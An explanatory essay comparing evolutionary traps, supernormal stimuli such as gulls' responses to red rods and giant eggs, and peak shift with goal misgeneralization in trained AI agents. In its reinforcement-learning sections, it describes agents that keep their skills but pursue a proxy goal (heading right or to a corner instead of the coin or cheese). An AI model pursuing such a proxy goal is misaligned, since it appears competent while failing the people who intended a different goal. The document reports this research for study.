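# Evolutionary traps, supernormal stimuli and environmental mismatch as analogues of goal misgeneralization

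## Cues, outcomes and changed environments

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a trained AI system keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue something that only correlated with success during training. Biologists see a similar failure in animals that keep responding to a feature of their surroundings even though it no longer goes with survival and reproduction, as it once did. AI safety researchers use the comparison in arguments about what goals advanced AI systems will end up with.

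Each May and June, mayflies near a mountain creek outside Budapest swarm and mate over a dry asphalt road and lay their eggs on it, where all the eggs die. In *Why do mayflies lay their eggs en masse on dry asphalt roads?*, Kriska, Horváth and Andrikovics (1998) traced this to how mayflies find water. The insects detect water by the horizontally polarized light it reflects, and smooth, dark asphalt reflects the same kind of light.

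In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained a program to reach a coin in a video game. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the program still dodged the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

The behavior looks competent in both failures. The mayflies fly and lay eggs over the road just as they do over the creek, and the program plays well.

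### Natural selection and fitness

Charles Darwin and Alfred Wallace described natural selection in 1858. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* retells one of Darwin's examples, in which wolves differ in leg length. Long-legged wolves run faster, catch more prey and starve less often, so they leave more young, which inherit their long legs. Over many generations, long legs spread through the population.

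The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced the argument for evolution by natural selection to three conditions: individuals differ, offspring resemble their parents more than other individuals, and different variants leave different numbers of offspring. Philosophers have found counterexamples (a population can meet all three conditions without changing if selection holds two variants in balance), but the conditions are adequate for a case like the wolves. None of them requires a plan or a preference, so a wolf need not want long legs or pups.

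Fitness is the expected contribution of offspring, or of gene copies, to later generations. The glossary of *A unified framework for measuring selection on cellular lineages and traits* defines the fitness of a trait as $N_1/N_0$, where $N_1$ is the average number of descendants left by $N_0$ individuals with the trait. Because fitness is an expectation, a wolf that dies in a rockfall before breeding may still have been the fittest of its litter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness*, many philosophers therefore treat fitness as a propensity, like the fragility of a glass that never breaks. If fitness were the actual number of offspring, "the fittest leave the most offspring" would be true by definition and would explain nothing.

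The average number of offspring is not enough to define the propensity exactly. In an example that the entry borrows from the philosopher Robert Brandon, one organism has two offspring every year, and another has one in odd years and three in even years. Both average two a year, but over two years the first line of descent multiplies by 2 × 2 = 4 and the second by 1 × 3 = 3, so the first grows faster. A definition that the entry rates as promising instead averages long-run growth over every line of descent that an individual might start. Whichever formula is right, fitness depends on future generations, so no animal can perceive it.

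### Why animals act on cues

Animals perceive cues, which are features such as brightness, colour, temperature or day length. *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition* gives the example of some bats that find the frogs they eat by listening for the frogs' mating calls. Some problems can be solved without cues, as when an animal's poison defends it against predators it hasn't detected, but the animal has to use resources on the poison even on days when no predator comes. An animal that responds to cues avoids this constant use of resources but depends on the cues.

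Relying on cues is hard to avoid because the outcome of a choice usually comes after the choice. *A Framework for Understanding Ecological Traps and an Evaluation of Existing Evidence* (Robertson and Hutto, 2006) makes this point about habitat. For example, a bird that feeds on insects may settle where the leaves are fresh and green. Its success depends on the supply of insects later in the season, which it cannot measure when it settles. Green leaves are a fair guide to that supply, but they stop being one if forest managers spray the insects, because the leaves stay green.

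McNamara, Barta and colleagues (2011), in *Cues and the optimal timing of activities under environmental changes*, turned this kind of dependence into a model, which shows what a change in the environment costs. Each year has a best possible date $T^*$ for some activity, such as laying eggs. The animal has to start preparing well before, so it cannot wait to see what $T^*$ turns out to be. It has only a cue $c$, say the date on which the temperature passes some threshold. Missing the best date costs fitness in proportion to the square of the miss, $K(T-T^*)^2$, where $K$ is a constant. If the cue and the best date follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho$, the best rule open to the animal is a straight line:

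$$\hat{T}(c) = \mu_T + \rho\,\frac{\sigma_T}{\sigma_C}\,(c-\mu_C)$$

Here $\mu_T$ and $\sigma_T$ are the mean and standard deviation of the best date, and $\mu_C$ and $\sigma_C$ are those of the cue. The rule starts from the average best date and shifts it earlier or later with the cue, but by less when the correlation is weak. An animal that follows this rule still loses $K\sigma_T^2(1-\rho^2)$ on average, because the cue is imperfect. At a correlation of 0.75, the cue removes a little over half the loss that an animal with no cue would suffer.

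Now let the environment change. Until the animals evolve or learn a new rule, they follow the old line. Suppose the average best date moves by $\alpha_T$ standard deviations and the average cue by $\alpha_C$, with everything else as before. The added loss is

$$K\sigma_T^2(\alpha_T-\rho\,\alpha_C)^2$$

When $\alpha_T=\rho\,\alpha_C$, the old rule works as well as it did before, however far the climate has moved. The loss rises when the best date shifts by a different amount than the shift in the cue predicts. Day length is the clearest example because it does not change with the climate, so $\alpha_C=0$. If the best date then moves by one standard deviation, an unchanged animal whose cue had a correlation of 0.75 with that date sees its average loss more than triple, from about 0.44 to about 1.44 in units of $K\sigma_T^2$.

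McNamara and colleagues point to long-distance migrants that time their spring journey by day length, and whose numbers have fallen as the best arrival date in Europe has shifted. Environmental change can also happen to improve timing, as with willow tits, whose laying dates now match the peak in their food better than before.

In *Ecological and evolutionary traps*, Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman (2002) introduced the term "evolutionary trap" for the harmful cases, in which a formerly reliable cue now leads an animal to a worse choice than others available to it.

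### What drives a behaviour, and why it spread

Mayflies lay on water because the eggs survive there, but they may not be trying to make their eggs survive. These claims are easy to confuse, so biologists separate two kinds of explanation. The proximate mechanism of a behaviour is whatever produces it now. In the mayfly, the mechanism consists of eyes that detect polarized light and a nervous system that steers the insect towards it. The selected function is the effect through which ancestors with that mechanism left more offspring, in this case getting eggs into water.

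Nesse (2018), in *Tinbergen's four questions*, traces the distinction between "proximate" and "ultimate" questions to the biologist Ernst Mayr. The word "ultimate" misled people, and Mayr later preferred "evolutionary". The ethologist Niko Tinbergen divided each kind of question in two. Proximate questions cover a trait's mechanism and its development over the animal's life, and evolutionary questions cover the trait's history and its value for survival.

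Mayr's example was a warbler that left his place in New Hampshire on the night of 25 August. *Neo-Darwinists and Neo-Aristotelians*, an article on the language of purpose in biology, reports his explanation that the bird left because its ancestors had behaved in the same heritable way and reproduced successfully. On this view, the warbler acted through an inherited mechanism, and nobody has to credit it with any goal, including fitness.

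The same holds for the mayfly on the road. Its proximate mechanism works as it did over the creek, but it no longer serves its function because the surface below is not water.

### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation and takes an action. The environment then changes in response and returns a number called the reward. In the coin game, the observation is the picture on the screen and the actions are the character's moves. Langosco and colleagues set the reward at 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else.

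The rule that turns observations into actions is the policy. In the coin game it is a neural network, a long calculation with a great many adjustable numbers in it. Training consists of playing many rounds and adjusting those numbers so that actions which led to more reward become more likely. The quantity that training pushes up is the expected return of the policy $\pi$:

$$V^R(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big]$$

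$R$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ and arriving in state $s_{t+1}$. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over random outcomes.

Here too the outcome comes after the choice, since the character must cross a whole level before it earns any reward. The reward goes to the training procedure and is not part of the picture on the screen. After training, the policy maps pictures to moves, and it would make the same moves if no reward were calculated.

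A distribution is a list of possible situations and how often each occurs. A distribution shift is a change in those situations or their frequencies after training. The shift in the coin game was narrow because it changed only one regularity, the place of the coin. The agent was already used to unfamiliar layouts, since it had trained on program-generated levels with varied layouts.

Because of that regularity, two goals coincided. The intended goal is what the reward measures, here reaching the coin. A proxy goal is another goal that coincides with it in training, such as reaching the right-hand end. The reward was correct throughout and was never given for reaching the right-hand end as such.

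*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) formalizes the idea with a maze in which a mouse has to find cheese, usually in the top-left corner. The paper defines one reward function for reaching the cheese and another for reaching the corner, then distinguishes maze layouts by whether every policy that is optimal for the corner is also optimal for the cheese. This is true when the cheese is in the corner, so training on that layout, however long, cannot discourage a policy that heads for the corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, a policy can be optimal for the corner but poor for the cheese, and training on that layout discourages it.

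This correction may not matter if displaced cheese is rare enough in training. Training never finds exactly the best policy, so allow it a margin of error $\varepsilon$, and scale the return on every layout to lie between 0 and 1. A policy that always goes to the corner loses nothing when the cheese is there and at most 1 when it is not. If displaced cheese makes up a fraction $\alpha$ of the training layouts, the policy's average loss is at most $\alpha$, which is within the margin of error whenever $\alpha\le\varepsilon$. If the cheese is later displaced in a fraction $\beta$ of layouts, and the corner policy loses more than $C$ on each of them, its average loss is more than $\beta C$. With $\alpha$ at 0.01, $\beta$ at 0.9 and $C$ at 0.5, the average loss is at most 0.01 in training and more than 0.45 afterwards.

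This proves that a corner policy can survive training, but whether it does depends on which rules the learning procedure finds easily. Langosco and colleagues expect proxies to be easier to find, because a proxy may rest on simpler features than the intended goal or may give the learner useful information more often.

### The pattern in three steps

Put generally, the mayfly and the game-playing agent go wrong like this:

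1. A process selects behaviour by its results. In mayflies the process is natural selection and the result is offspring, while in the agent the process is training and the result is reward.
2. Several inner rules would give equally good results in the original setting, so the process has no grounds for preferring the one that an observer might have hoped for. "Fly to water" and "fly to horizontally polarized light" come to the same thing along a creek with no road beside it, as "get the coin" and "go right" do when the coin is always on the right.
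3. A new setting separates the rules. The animal or agent goes on following the one it has.

Biologists and machine-learning researchers identified a similar problem independently. Houston, McNamara and Steer, in *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?*, observe that several rules may perform well in the environment where they evolved, but some may do very badly in a new one, such as a laboratory. Machine-learning researchers call the equivalent problem underspecification, meaning that many patterns a network could learn fit the training data equally well.

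The three steps are general enough to also describe a student who has memorized past exam papers, so sharing them does not make the animal and machine cases the same phenomenon. How closely the two cases match is an open question. Langosco and colleagues themselves draw the analogy with evolution, which optimizes for fitness, yet humans care more about food or love than about the number of their descendants. They trace the analogy's use in public discussion of AI back to at least 2016.

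The analogy might fail in at least two places. In the machine case, a "goal" is a reward function that the agent appears to be optimizing, whereas Mayr could explain his warbler's behavior without giving it any goal. Also, someone chose the coin and intended the agent to reach it, but no one intended mayflies to have descendants.

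## Supernormal stimuli: why an exaggerated cue can beat the real thing

The mayflies near Budapest respond to a road as they would to water. Some animals respond more strongly to an artificial object than to the natural one it replaces. Ethologists, the biologists who study animal behaviour, call such an object a supernormal stimulus. Natural selection could only act on responses to things that an animal's ancestors met, and the response may keep getting stronger as a cue is exaggerated beyond that range.

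### Gull chicks and a red rod

Herring gulls have a yellow bill with a red spot near the tip. Newly hatched chicks peck at the spot, which prompts the parent to regurgitate food. In experiments published in 1950, Tinbergen and Perdeck showed chicks a series of model heads, each slightly altered. Some models with a long, narrow bill drew more pecks than a normal head. A long, thin red rod with three white rings near its tip drew the most, though it looks very little like a gull.

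Tinbergen and Perdeck ran no statistical tests on the rod. Almost sixty years later, Ross-Smith repeated the comparison with a closely related species in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus* (2009). She hatched 31 chicks in an incubator, so none had seen a parent, and tested them when they were about a day old. The rod drew an average of 21.7 pecks in 30 seconds, against 17.1 for a card model of an adult's head in profile. The effect is real, but the rod's 27% advantage over the card model is modest for such a famous example.

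Tinbergen and Perdeck had suggested that a chick crouching in the nest first sees its parent's bill from below, where the spot looks long and thin like the rod. Ross-Smith tested this with a card model of the head seen from below. The model drew 16.2 pecks, no better than the profile. The suggestion also does not easily explain why the chicks of laughing gulls and black-headed gulls, which have no red spot, show supernormal pecking too.

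To find out which features of the rod mattered, Ross-Smith added them to the model head one at a time and tested 22 more chicks. The plain head drew 10.4 pecks. A longer or thinner bill made almost no difference, and a red bill raised the count to 13.9, a difference that could have been due to chance. Three white stripes raised it to 17.1, and the complete rod drew 20.9. Stripes alone accounted for nearly two-thirds of the rod's advantage over the plain head, although the parent's bill has no stripes to exaggerate.

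The advantage also depends on what else a chick sees. In another test, Ross-Smith used models that had three of the rod's four features. This time the plain head drew 20.1 pecks and the rod 22.0, a difference that could be due to chance. She suspects that the attractive models made the chicks peck more at everything.

The rod may not even be a supernormal bill. In the first week, gulls bring their chicks soft food such as worms and small fish, which can be thin, reddish and ringed, like the rod. Ross-Smith cites an experiment by Conover and Miller in which gull chicks peeped at realistic heads, as they do near a parent, but stayed fairly quiet while pecking vigorously at rods. In her own tests, chicks tended to choose food that shared the rod's stripes, colour or thinness. She found some support for the idea that the rod triggers a feeding preference, but could not rule out that it just happens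 to excite the chick's nervous system.

### What ten Cate found in the old data

In another gull-chick experiment, published in 1948, Tinbergen used model heads whose yellow bills had patches of various colours. Carel ten Cate of Leiden University compared a surviving summary of the data with the published accounts and found that the chicks had pecked more at a black patch than at a red one, although biologists often cite the experiment as proof that chicks prefer red. Machteld (2013), a former doctoral student of ten Cate's, reprints the abstracts of the two papers that ten Cate and his colleagues published on the subject in 2009.

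Tinbergen had blamed the result on having shown the red-patched model more often than the others, and he later adjusted the figures to compensate. His subsequent accounts departed further from the data, and he eventually described an experiment he had never carried out, in which he had shown all the models equally often.

Ten Cate and colleagues ran both versions of the experiment with replicas of the original models. When they showed the red patch more often than the rest, the chicks again did not favour it, because they lost interest in it disproportionately. When they showed every model equally often, the chicks preferred red, and the order of the other models did not change. Tinbergen's correction was about right, although he had no experiment to justify it.

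The preference for red is therefore better supported now than when Tinbergen announced it. The 2009 papers deal only with the colour of the patch, and the best evidence for the rod result is Ross-Smith's work.

### Giant eggs and beer bottles

Gulls roll back an egg they find just outside the nest, so an experimenter can offer two eggs and see which one the gull retrieves. Tinbergen tried this with a giant egg and a normal one, and reported the result in *The Herring Gull's World* (1953). According to a passage copied out by a gull enthusiast who posts as sarahdalgulls, the gulls chose the giant egg all six times and "became very excited and made frantic attempts to cover it". Six choices are few, but there was only a 1 in 64 chance of this result if the gulls were choosing at random. Tinbergen also reported that oystercatchers, which are much smaller than gulls, mostly chose an egg far larger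 than their own.

Rudolf Drent and Gerard Baerends, a former student of Tinbergen's, studied the same behaviour on a far larger scale. Over twelve breeding seasons between 1951 and 1974, their group offered herring gulls pairs of artificial eggs (Ruwet 1999, *L'univers du goéland argenté (Larus argentatus)*). Baerends decorated about two hundred of these dummies and took them to a colony on the Dutch island of Terschelling, according to the University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs*.

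Delius (1984), reviewing *The Herring Gull and its Egg*, reports that the gulls were more likely to retrieve larger dummy eggs, across a range from half to twice the length of a normal egg. They also had a weaker preference for the normal size, which the researchers attributed to fear of the largest dummies. The gulls preferred green, followed by brown, yellow, blue and red, even though brown was close to the most common colour of real eggs. They also preferred many small, dark speckles to a few large, pale ones. Odd shapes, such as cylinders and prisms, did worse than egg shapes, but the gulls still retrieved them and sat on them.

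These features seemed to add up. If $V$ is how strongly a dummy attracts retrieval, the finding amounts to

$$V = v_{\text{size}} + v_{\text{shape}} + v_{\text{colour}} + v_{\text{speckling}}$$

where each term depends on one feature alone. A gull that works like this has no need of a complete picture of an egg to compare things with. An object can beat a real egg by scoring well on every feature, even if no egg has ever combined them. Baerends and Drent's group made such an object, a green, densely speckled dummy half as large again as a normal egg, and it clearly beat real eggs. It did so in spite of a handicap, because their plain copies of natural eggs had done worse than the real thing, for reasons that Delius thought they never adequately explained.

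Delius also had doubts about the method. The group chose their tests in sequence, which they compared to playing chess with the gulls, but they never explained the rules clearly enough for others to repeat the tests easily. Unlike Delius's account, the University of Groningen's short one says that colour did not interest the gulls. The detailed colour ranking is the better guide, especially because the least popular colours made some gulls stop incubating.

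The best-known case outside birds is an Australian beetle, *Julodimorpha bakewelli*. In 1983 the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz reported that males were trying to mate with discarded beer bottles. The bottles were brown "stubbies" with small raised beads of glass, and the females are large, brown and covered in small pits. When Gwynne and Rentz set out four more bottles, two had attracted males within half an hour. This is weaker evidence of a supernormal response than the egg experiments, because nobody offered the males a bottle and a female side by side. It does show that the males accept a bottle as a mate, and that they lose more time by doing so than a chick does by pecking at a rod for half a minute.

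### Peak shift

Psychologists can produce a similar overshoot within one animal's lifetime. They reward the animal for responding to one stimulus, $S_1$, but not to another, $S_2$, which differs from $S_1$ along a single dimension such as colour. Afterwards the animal often responds most strongly to a stimulus it has never seen, which lies beyond $S_1$ on the side away from $S_2$. Hanson demonstrated this effect, called peak shift, in 1959 with pigeons that he rewarded for pecking at a yellowish-green light but not at a slightly yellower one. The pigeons then pecked most at a light greener than the rewarded one.

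The usual explanation goes like this:

1. Reward builds up a tendency to respond to $S_1$. The tendency spreads to similar stimuli and weakens as they become less similar. A graph of this is called a generalization gradient.
2. The lack of reward builds up a tendency to hold back from $S_2$, which spreads in the same way.
3. The response to any stimulus is the first tendency minus the second.
4. Since $S_1$ resembles $S_2$, the animal holds back a little even from $S_1$. A stimulus slightly further from $S_2$ is still very like $S_1$ but less like $S_2$, so it gets a stronger response.

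Roelofs, Boleij and colleagues (2016), in *Making Decisions under Ambiguity*, draw both gradients as bell curves. The response to a stimulus at position $x$ is then

$$r(x) = A\,e^{-(x-S_1)^2/2s^2} - B\,e^{-(x-S_2)^2/2s^2}$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are the strengths of the two tendencies and $s$ is how widely they spread. Put the rewarded stimulus at 0 and the unrewarded one at −1, and let $s=1$, $A=1$ and $B=0.5$:

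| Position $x$ | Tendency to respond | Tendency to hold back | Response $r(x)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (unrewarded) | 0.607 | 0.500 | 0.107 |
| 0 (rewarded) | 1.000 | 0.303 | 0.697 |
| 0.3 | 0.956 | 0.215 | 0.741 |
| 1 | 0.607 | 0.068 | 0.539 |

The response is about 0.70 at the rewarded stimulus and reaches its maximum of about 0.74 near $x=0.3$. Different numbers would change the size of the shift but not its direction, because at $S_1$ the first curve is flat at its peak while the second is still falling. A small step away from $S_2$ therefore increases the difference between them.

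If $B$ rises to 0.8, the peak moves out to about 0.45, where the response is about 21% higher than at $S_1$. If $B$ stays at 0.5 but the unrewarded stimulus moves to −3, the peak is less than 0.02 from $S_1$. This agrees with Roelofs and colleagues' observation that peak shift occurs particularly when the two training stimuli are fairly similar.

Strang and Muth (2023), in *Judgement bias may be explained by shifts in stimulus response curves*, found a weak version in bumblebees. They used artificial flowers in six colours, A to F, spaced between green and blue. Flowers of colour C held sugar water and those of colour F held plain water. Once a bee was choosing correctly eight times out of ten, it got a panel of 24 flowers in all six colours, none with any sugar. The bees visited B, the colour next to C on the side away from F, about as often as C itself. In a follow-up meant to eliminate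 the shift, they trained bees on a rewarded colour alone, which removes the second curve.

### Why an untrained chick would overshoot

Peak shift depends on training, but Ross-Smith's chicks had come straight from an incubator. For this reason, biologists have traditionally treated supernormal responses as innate and peak shift as learned. Ghirlanda and Enquist, who study how animals generalize, argue that the two are essentially the same phenomenon. If so, something in the species' past must have taken the place of training.

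The psychologist John Staddon proposed in 1975 that natural selection could produce a preference for exaggerated stimuli. If gulls that rolled pebbles into their nests or preferred undersized eggs left fewer chicks, selection would act against responding to objects that are too small. Nothing would act against a preference for eggs of twice the normal size, because no gull ever found one. With a penalty only for choosing objects that are too small, the strongest response can end up at a size larger than the normal egg, just as it ends up beyond $S_1$ in the worked example.

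Delius's review supports part of this, pointing out that herring gulls, unlike some other species, are under no pressure to evolve very precise recognition of their eggs. Staddon's proposal explains colour less well. Gulls preferred green to brown, although brown was closer to the usual colour of an egg, and it is hard to say what mistake this preference would have helped them avoid.

Another explanation treats the excess as a by-product of recognition. Enquist and Arak simulated recognition with small neural networks, which are simpler relatives of the one that plays the coin game. A network that learns to tell a few patterns apart will also give some output for every other pattern, and training does not check those outputs. Take the simplest possible case, a network that has to respond to birds with a tail of length 2 but not to birds with a tail of length 1. It could do this by multiplying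 tail length by a positive number and responding whenever the result passes a threshold between the two. A tail of length 3 would then produce a stronger output than either, though the task never required it. (Engineers have since found images that over-excite much larger networks.)

Animals do seem to have some such preferences, which stay hidden until the right stimulus appears. Ross-Smith cites female frogs of the species *Physalaemus coloradorum*, which prefer mating calls with an extra sound at the end, one that males of a related species make but their own males never do. Female least auklets, small seabirds, prefer males with a crest, although males of their species have none. Staddon's argument depends on a natural range with mistakes at one end, so it does not apply to a crest that no male of the species has.

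Simulations can show only that recognition may produce a preference like this, and a gull's brain may work differently. Still, the two explanations fit together well. Recognizing one thing among others tends to create a bias towards exaggeration, and selection does not remove the bias as long as nothing in nature exploits it.

A third possibility is that a more intense stimulus produces a stronger response. Kosaki and Pearce (2015), in *Asymmetrical Generalization of Length in the Rat*, cite rabbits that learned to blink at a faint tone and then responded more strongly to louder ones. A review of 67 experiments from Pavlov's laboratory found a similar bias towards stronger lights, whistles and bells.

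Kosaki and Pearce tested whether length works like loudness. They put rats in a square pool of cloudy water with two platforms hidden just below the surface. Two of the walls each had a black panel marking a platform. The panels were 50 cm wide for one group of 12 rats and 100 cm wide for another. After training, the experimenters removed the platforms, put one panel of each width on opposite walls, and timed how long the rats searched near each.

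The rats trained with the 50 cm panel spent more time near the 100 cm one, which they had never seen. The rats trained with the 100 cm panel showed no clear preference. A second experiment with panels of 25 and 50 cm gave the same pattern. In a third, the longer panel was four times as long as the shorter one. Rats trained with the 25 cm panel spent 29.4% of their time near the 100 cm panel and 25.2% near the familiar one, a difference that could have been due to chance.

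Stimulus intensity explains this result poorly. If longer panels were stronger stimuli, the rats trained with them should have spent more time at their panels from the start, and the panel four times as long should have drawn the strongest response, but neither happened. Kosaki and Pearce also considered whether a long panel works like a short one with something added. If it did, the rats should have responded about equally to both, but they responded more strongly to the long one.

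Peak shift explains the results better. A wall with no panel is in effect a panel of length zero that never led to a platform, so it can serve as $S_2$. Doubling the panel's length makes it less like the bare wall while keeping it fairly similar to the training panel, but quadrupling it makes it too different from the training panel. Kosaki and Pearce prefer this explanation but are cautious because they had no separate evidence that the rats had learned to avoid bare walls. If they are right, an animal can show peak shift without deliberate training on a second stimulus, because the absence of the rewarded one is enough.

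### Where the effect stops

Exaggeration usually works only up to a point. Ross-Smith varied the thickness of the red rod and counted the pecks of 54 chicks. A 1 mm rod drew 13.3 pecks in 30 seconds. Rods of 3 and 4.5 mm both drew 18.6, but the count fell to 15.7 at 12 mm. Most of her chicks also preferred 3 mm stripes to 6 mm ones. The simple tail-length network above predicts an ever-rising response, so it cannot fully explain the gulls' behaviour, although networks with more parts can produce a peak.

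Some animals show no supernormal response in tests where one might expect it. Kosaki and Pearce describe an earlier experiment by Grice and Saltz, who trained rats to approach a white circle for food. The rats approached a circle about a quarter larger just as readily and much larger circles less readily, and no circle drew a significantly stronger response than the training circle. Among birds, Staddon's argument predicts no preference for giant eggs wherever choosing the wrong egg is harmful. Guillemots nest packed together on bare cliff ledges and learn the colour and markings of their own egg, so they would treat an unusually large egg as another bird's.

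Humans who learn to tell two similar stimuli apart seldom show peak shift, according to *Rule-based generalization and peak shift in the presence of simple relational rules* (Lee and Livesey, 2018). They usually work out a rule, such as "the darker ones belong in the first group", and apply it most confidently at the extremes, so their responses keep rising where an animal's would fall. Lee and Livesey taught volunteers to sort displays of coloured circles by colour and size. Responses rose towards the extremes when the volunteers could use their rule throughout the test, but a peak shift appeared when the rule helped on only half of the trials.

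Writers on human behaviour often use "supernormal stimulus" much more loosely. In *Supernormal Stimuli* (2010) the psychologist Deirdre Barrett applies the idea to entertainment and other modern goods, and in an earlier book she treats junk food as an exaggerated version of what people evolved to crave. The gull experiments compared a natural object with an altered one, measured the response to both, and in Ross-Smith's case used chicks that had never seen either. High sales are weaker evidence than this, because price, habit and advertising also affect what people buy. Many of these goods also provide some of what people crave, such as the sugar in sweet food, whereas the red rod gave the chicks no food.

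## How an evolutionary trap forms and how one is demonstrated

In an evolutionary trap, an animal makes a choice that leaves it less likely to survive or with fewer offspring than another available choice would have. By contrast, a gull chick that pecks at a red rod for half a minute loses very little. Animals that live in poor habitat because they can't reach anything better are not in a trap either.

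### From habitat to any decision

The term "ecological trap" goes back to a 1972 paper by Dwernychuk and Boag on ducks that nested among gulls on islands. The ducks' eggs hatched well, but many of the young then died. In 1978 Gates and Gysel applied the idea to birds that nested most densely along the edges of clearings, where predators took the most nests. Battin wrote in a 2004 review, *When Good Animals Love Bad Habitats*, that the topic had come up irregularly for over thirty years and that the evidence was still largely anecdotal.

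All this work concerned where animals choose to live. Schlaepfer and colleagues pointed out that the same thing can go wrong in any decision an animal bases on a cue, such as when to migrate, what to eat or whom to mate with. They called all of these cases "evolutionary traps", so an ecological trap is an evolutionary trap that affects habitat choice.

They had in mind sudden changes made by humans. Robertson and Hutto agree that recent changes are the most likely cause, but add that a trap can also be old. If it takes up only a small part of the landscape, few animals fall into it, so selection against the preference for it stays weak.

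### Three ways to break the link

Robertson and Hutto describe three ways in which a trap can form. In the first, a cue becomes more attractive while the habitat's quality stays the same. Suppose birds judge a habitat by its number of shrubs, and a restoration project plants shrubs in a poor area. If the poor area then has as many shrubs as a better habitat nearby, the birds will settle in both equally readily. If it has more, they will prefer the poor area, much as gulls prefer an oversized egg.

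The outcome can also worsen while the cue stays the same, as in the forest that stays green after managers spray its insects. The birds then find the sprayed forest as attractive as the unsprayed one, although it has less food. The cue can also become more attractive as the outcome worsens. If the spray also made the leaves glisten and look fresher than unsprayed leaves, the birds would prefer the sprayed forest.

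In an equal-preference trap, animals like the worse option as much as the better one, and in a severe trap they prefer the worse one. An equal-preference trap catches animals roughly in proportion to how much of the landscape it occupies. A severe trap does more damage because it also draws animals away from good habitat.

In Robertson and Hutto's example, a fall in quality alone produces only an equal-preference trap, because they compare a sprayed forest with an unsprayed forest that looks identical. If the animals' favourite habitat deteriorates until it is worse than their second choice, they are in a severe trap even though no cue has changed.

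Some evidence on which traps work best comes from people who set them deliberately to control unwanted animals. Faunalytics' *Managing Wildlife Through 'Evolutionary Traps'* summarizes a review of 594 papers, of which 44 had clear evidence of such traps in use and 27 had data that the reviewers could combine. Traps that added a new resource or altered a cue reduced populations most, and severe preferences were associated with larger effects. Because people designed these traps to succeed, we can't use the results to estimate how much harm accidental traps do.

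### The decision rule behind a trap

A rule that leads an animal into a trap may have been the best possible one before the environment changed. Signal detection theory, which describes how to make yes-or-no decisions from noisy evidence, makes this precise.

Suppose that an animal meets surfaces one at a time and perceives a single cue $x$ from each. Accepting a good surface brings a benefit $B$, accepting a bad one costs $C$, and refusing brings nothing. The animal does best on average if it accepts whenever the expected benefit is larger than the expected cost. By Bayes' rule, this means accepting when

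$$\frac{f_{\text{good}}(x)}{f_{\text{bad}}(x)} > \frac{P(\text{bad})\times C}{P(\text{good})\times B}$$

The left side is the likelihood ratio, how much more often good surfaces produce that cue value than bad ones do. The right side is the threshold this ratio has to meet. It rises when bad surfaces are more common or mistakes do more harm.

Suppose an insect looking for water uses a cue whose values are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around a mean of 2 for water and 0 for land. If water and land are equally common and $B$ and $C$ are both 1, the right side equals 1. The likelihood ratio is $e^{2x-2}$, which exceeds 1 when $x>1$, so the insect should accept anything with a cue value above 1. It then accepts 84% of the water and 16% of the land, for an average payoff of +0.34 per encounter, which is the highest any rule based on this cue can achieve.

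Then a new, harmful surface appears, with a mean cue value of 3 and the same spread:

| Surface | Mean cue value | Share accepted | Payoff if accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 2 | 84% | +1 |
| Land | 0 | 16% | −1 |
| New surface | 3 | 98% | −1 |

The insect accepts the new surface more often than it accepts water, so this is a severe trap. If it meets all three surfaces equally often, its average payoff falls to about −0.10, and it would do better to refuse everything. If the new surface had a mean of 2 instead of 3, it would be an equal-preference trap, and the average payoff would be about −0.05.

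Raising the threshold does not solve the problem, because the new surface passes any threshold more often than water does. A higher threshold can even strengthen the preference for the new surface. If a mistake did five times as much harm as a success did good, the best threshold in the old environment would be about 1.8. An insect with that threshold accepts only 58% of the water but 88% of the new surface.

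A ceiling would help more. Suppose the original insect also refused any cue above 4. Water seldom produces such a strong cue, so the insect's ancestors would have gained 0.33 per encounter under this rule instead of 0.34. In the new environment, the rule would roughly halve the loss. Selection in the old environment would still have worked slightly against this safer rule.

This kind of calculation assumes that animals enter a changed environment with a rule tuned to the old one. Trimmer, Barrett and colleagues (2019) set out this approach in *Rapid environmental change in games* and then complicate it. They consider animals that compete over food. An aggressive animal takes all of it from a docile one, but two aggressive animals fight and one gets hurt. If the food is worth 1 and an injury is worth −2, the population settles at half aggressive and half docile behaviour. This mix could arise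 because half the animals are always aggressive, because every animal is aggressive half the time at random, or because each adjusts its aggression to the value of the food.

All three mechanisms give an average payoff of 0.25, so we can't tell them apart by payoff alone. If the value of the food then drops to 0.5, animals of fixed type average −0.125 if aggressive and +0.125 if docile. Animals that choose at random average zero, and those that adjust to the food average about 0.19. To predict how animals will fare after a change, we need to know the mechanism behind their behaviour as well as how well it worked before.

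Rules tuned to past conditions can also make animals miss opportunities. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* lists animals that underuse good habitat or avoid safe places that look dangerous, as well as the more familiar cases of animals that eat toxic food or fail to avoid new predators. In the example above, the insect would refuse a harmless new pond 84% of the time if the pond's cue looked like land's.

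### What counts as proof

Finding animals in a bad place does not prove that they are in a trap. Robertson and Hutto require evidence of three things:

1. The animals prefer one habitat to another, or like both equally.
2. Some reasonable measure of fitness, such as survival or the number of young raised, differs between the habitats.
3. Fitness is lower in the habitat that the animals prefer, or in one that they like equally well.

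Preference is the hardest to establish. Biologists have often inferred it from density, assuming that animals crowd into the places they prefer. But dominant animals can claim the best territories and force the rest to crowd together elsewhere, so density may be highest in places that few of the animals prefer. Tanalgo, Dela Cruz and Russo (2025), in *Susceptibility of bats to ecological and evolutionary traps*, warn that conservationists who concentrate on sites with many bats may overlook that those sites are traps.

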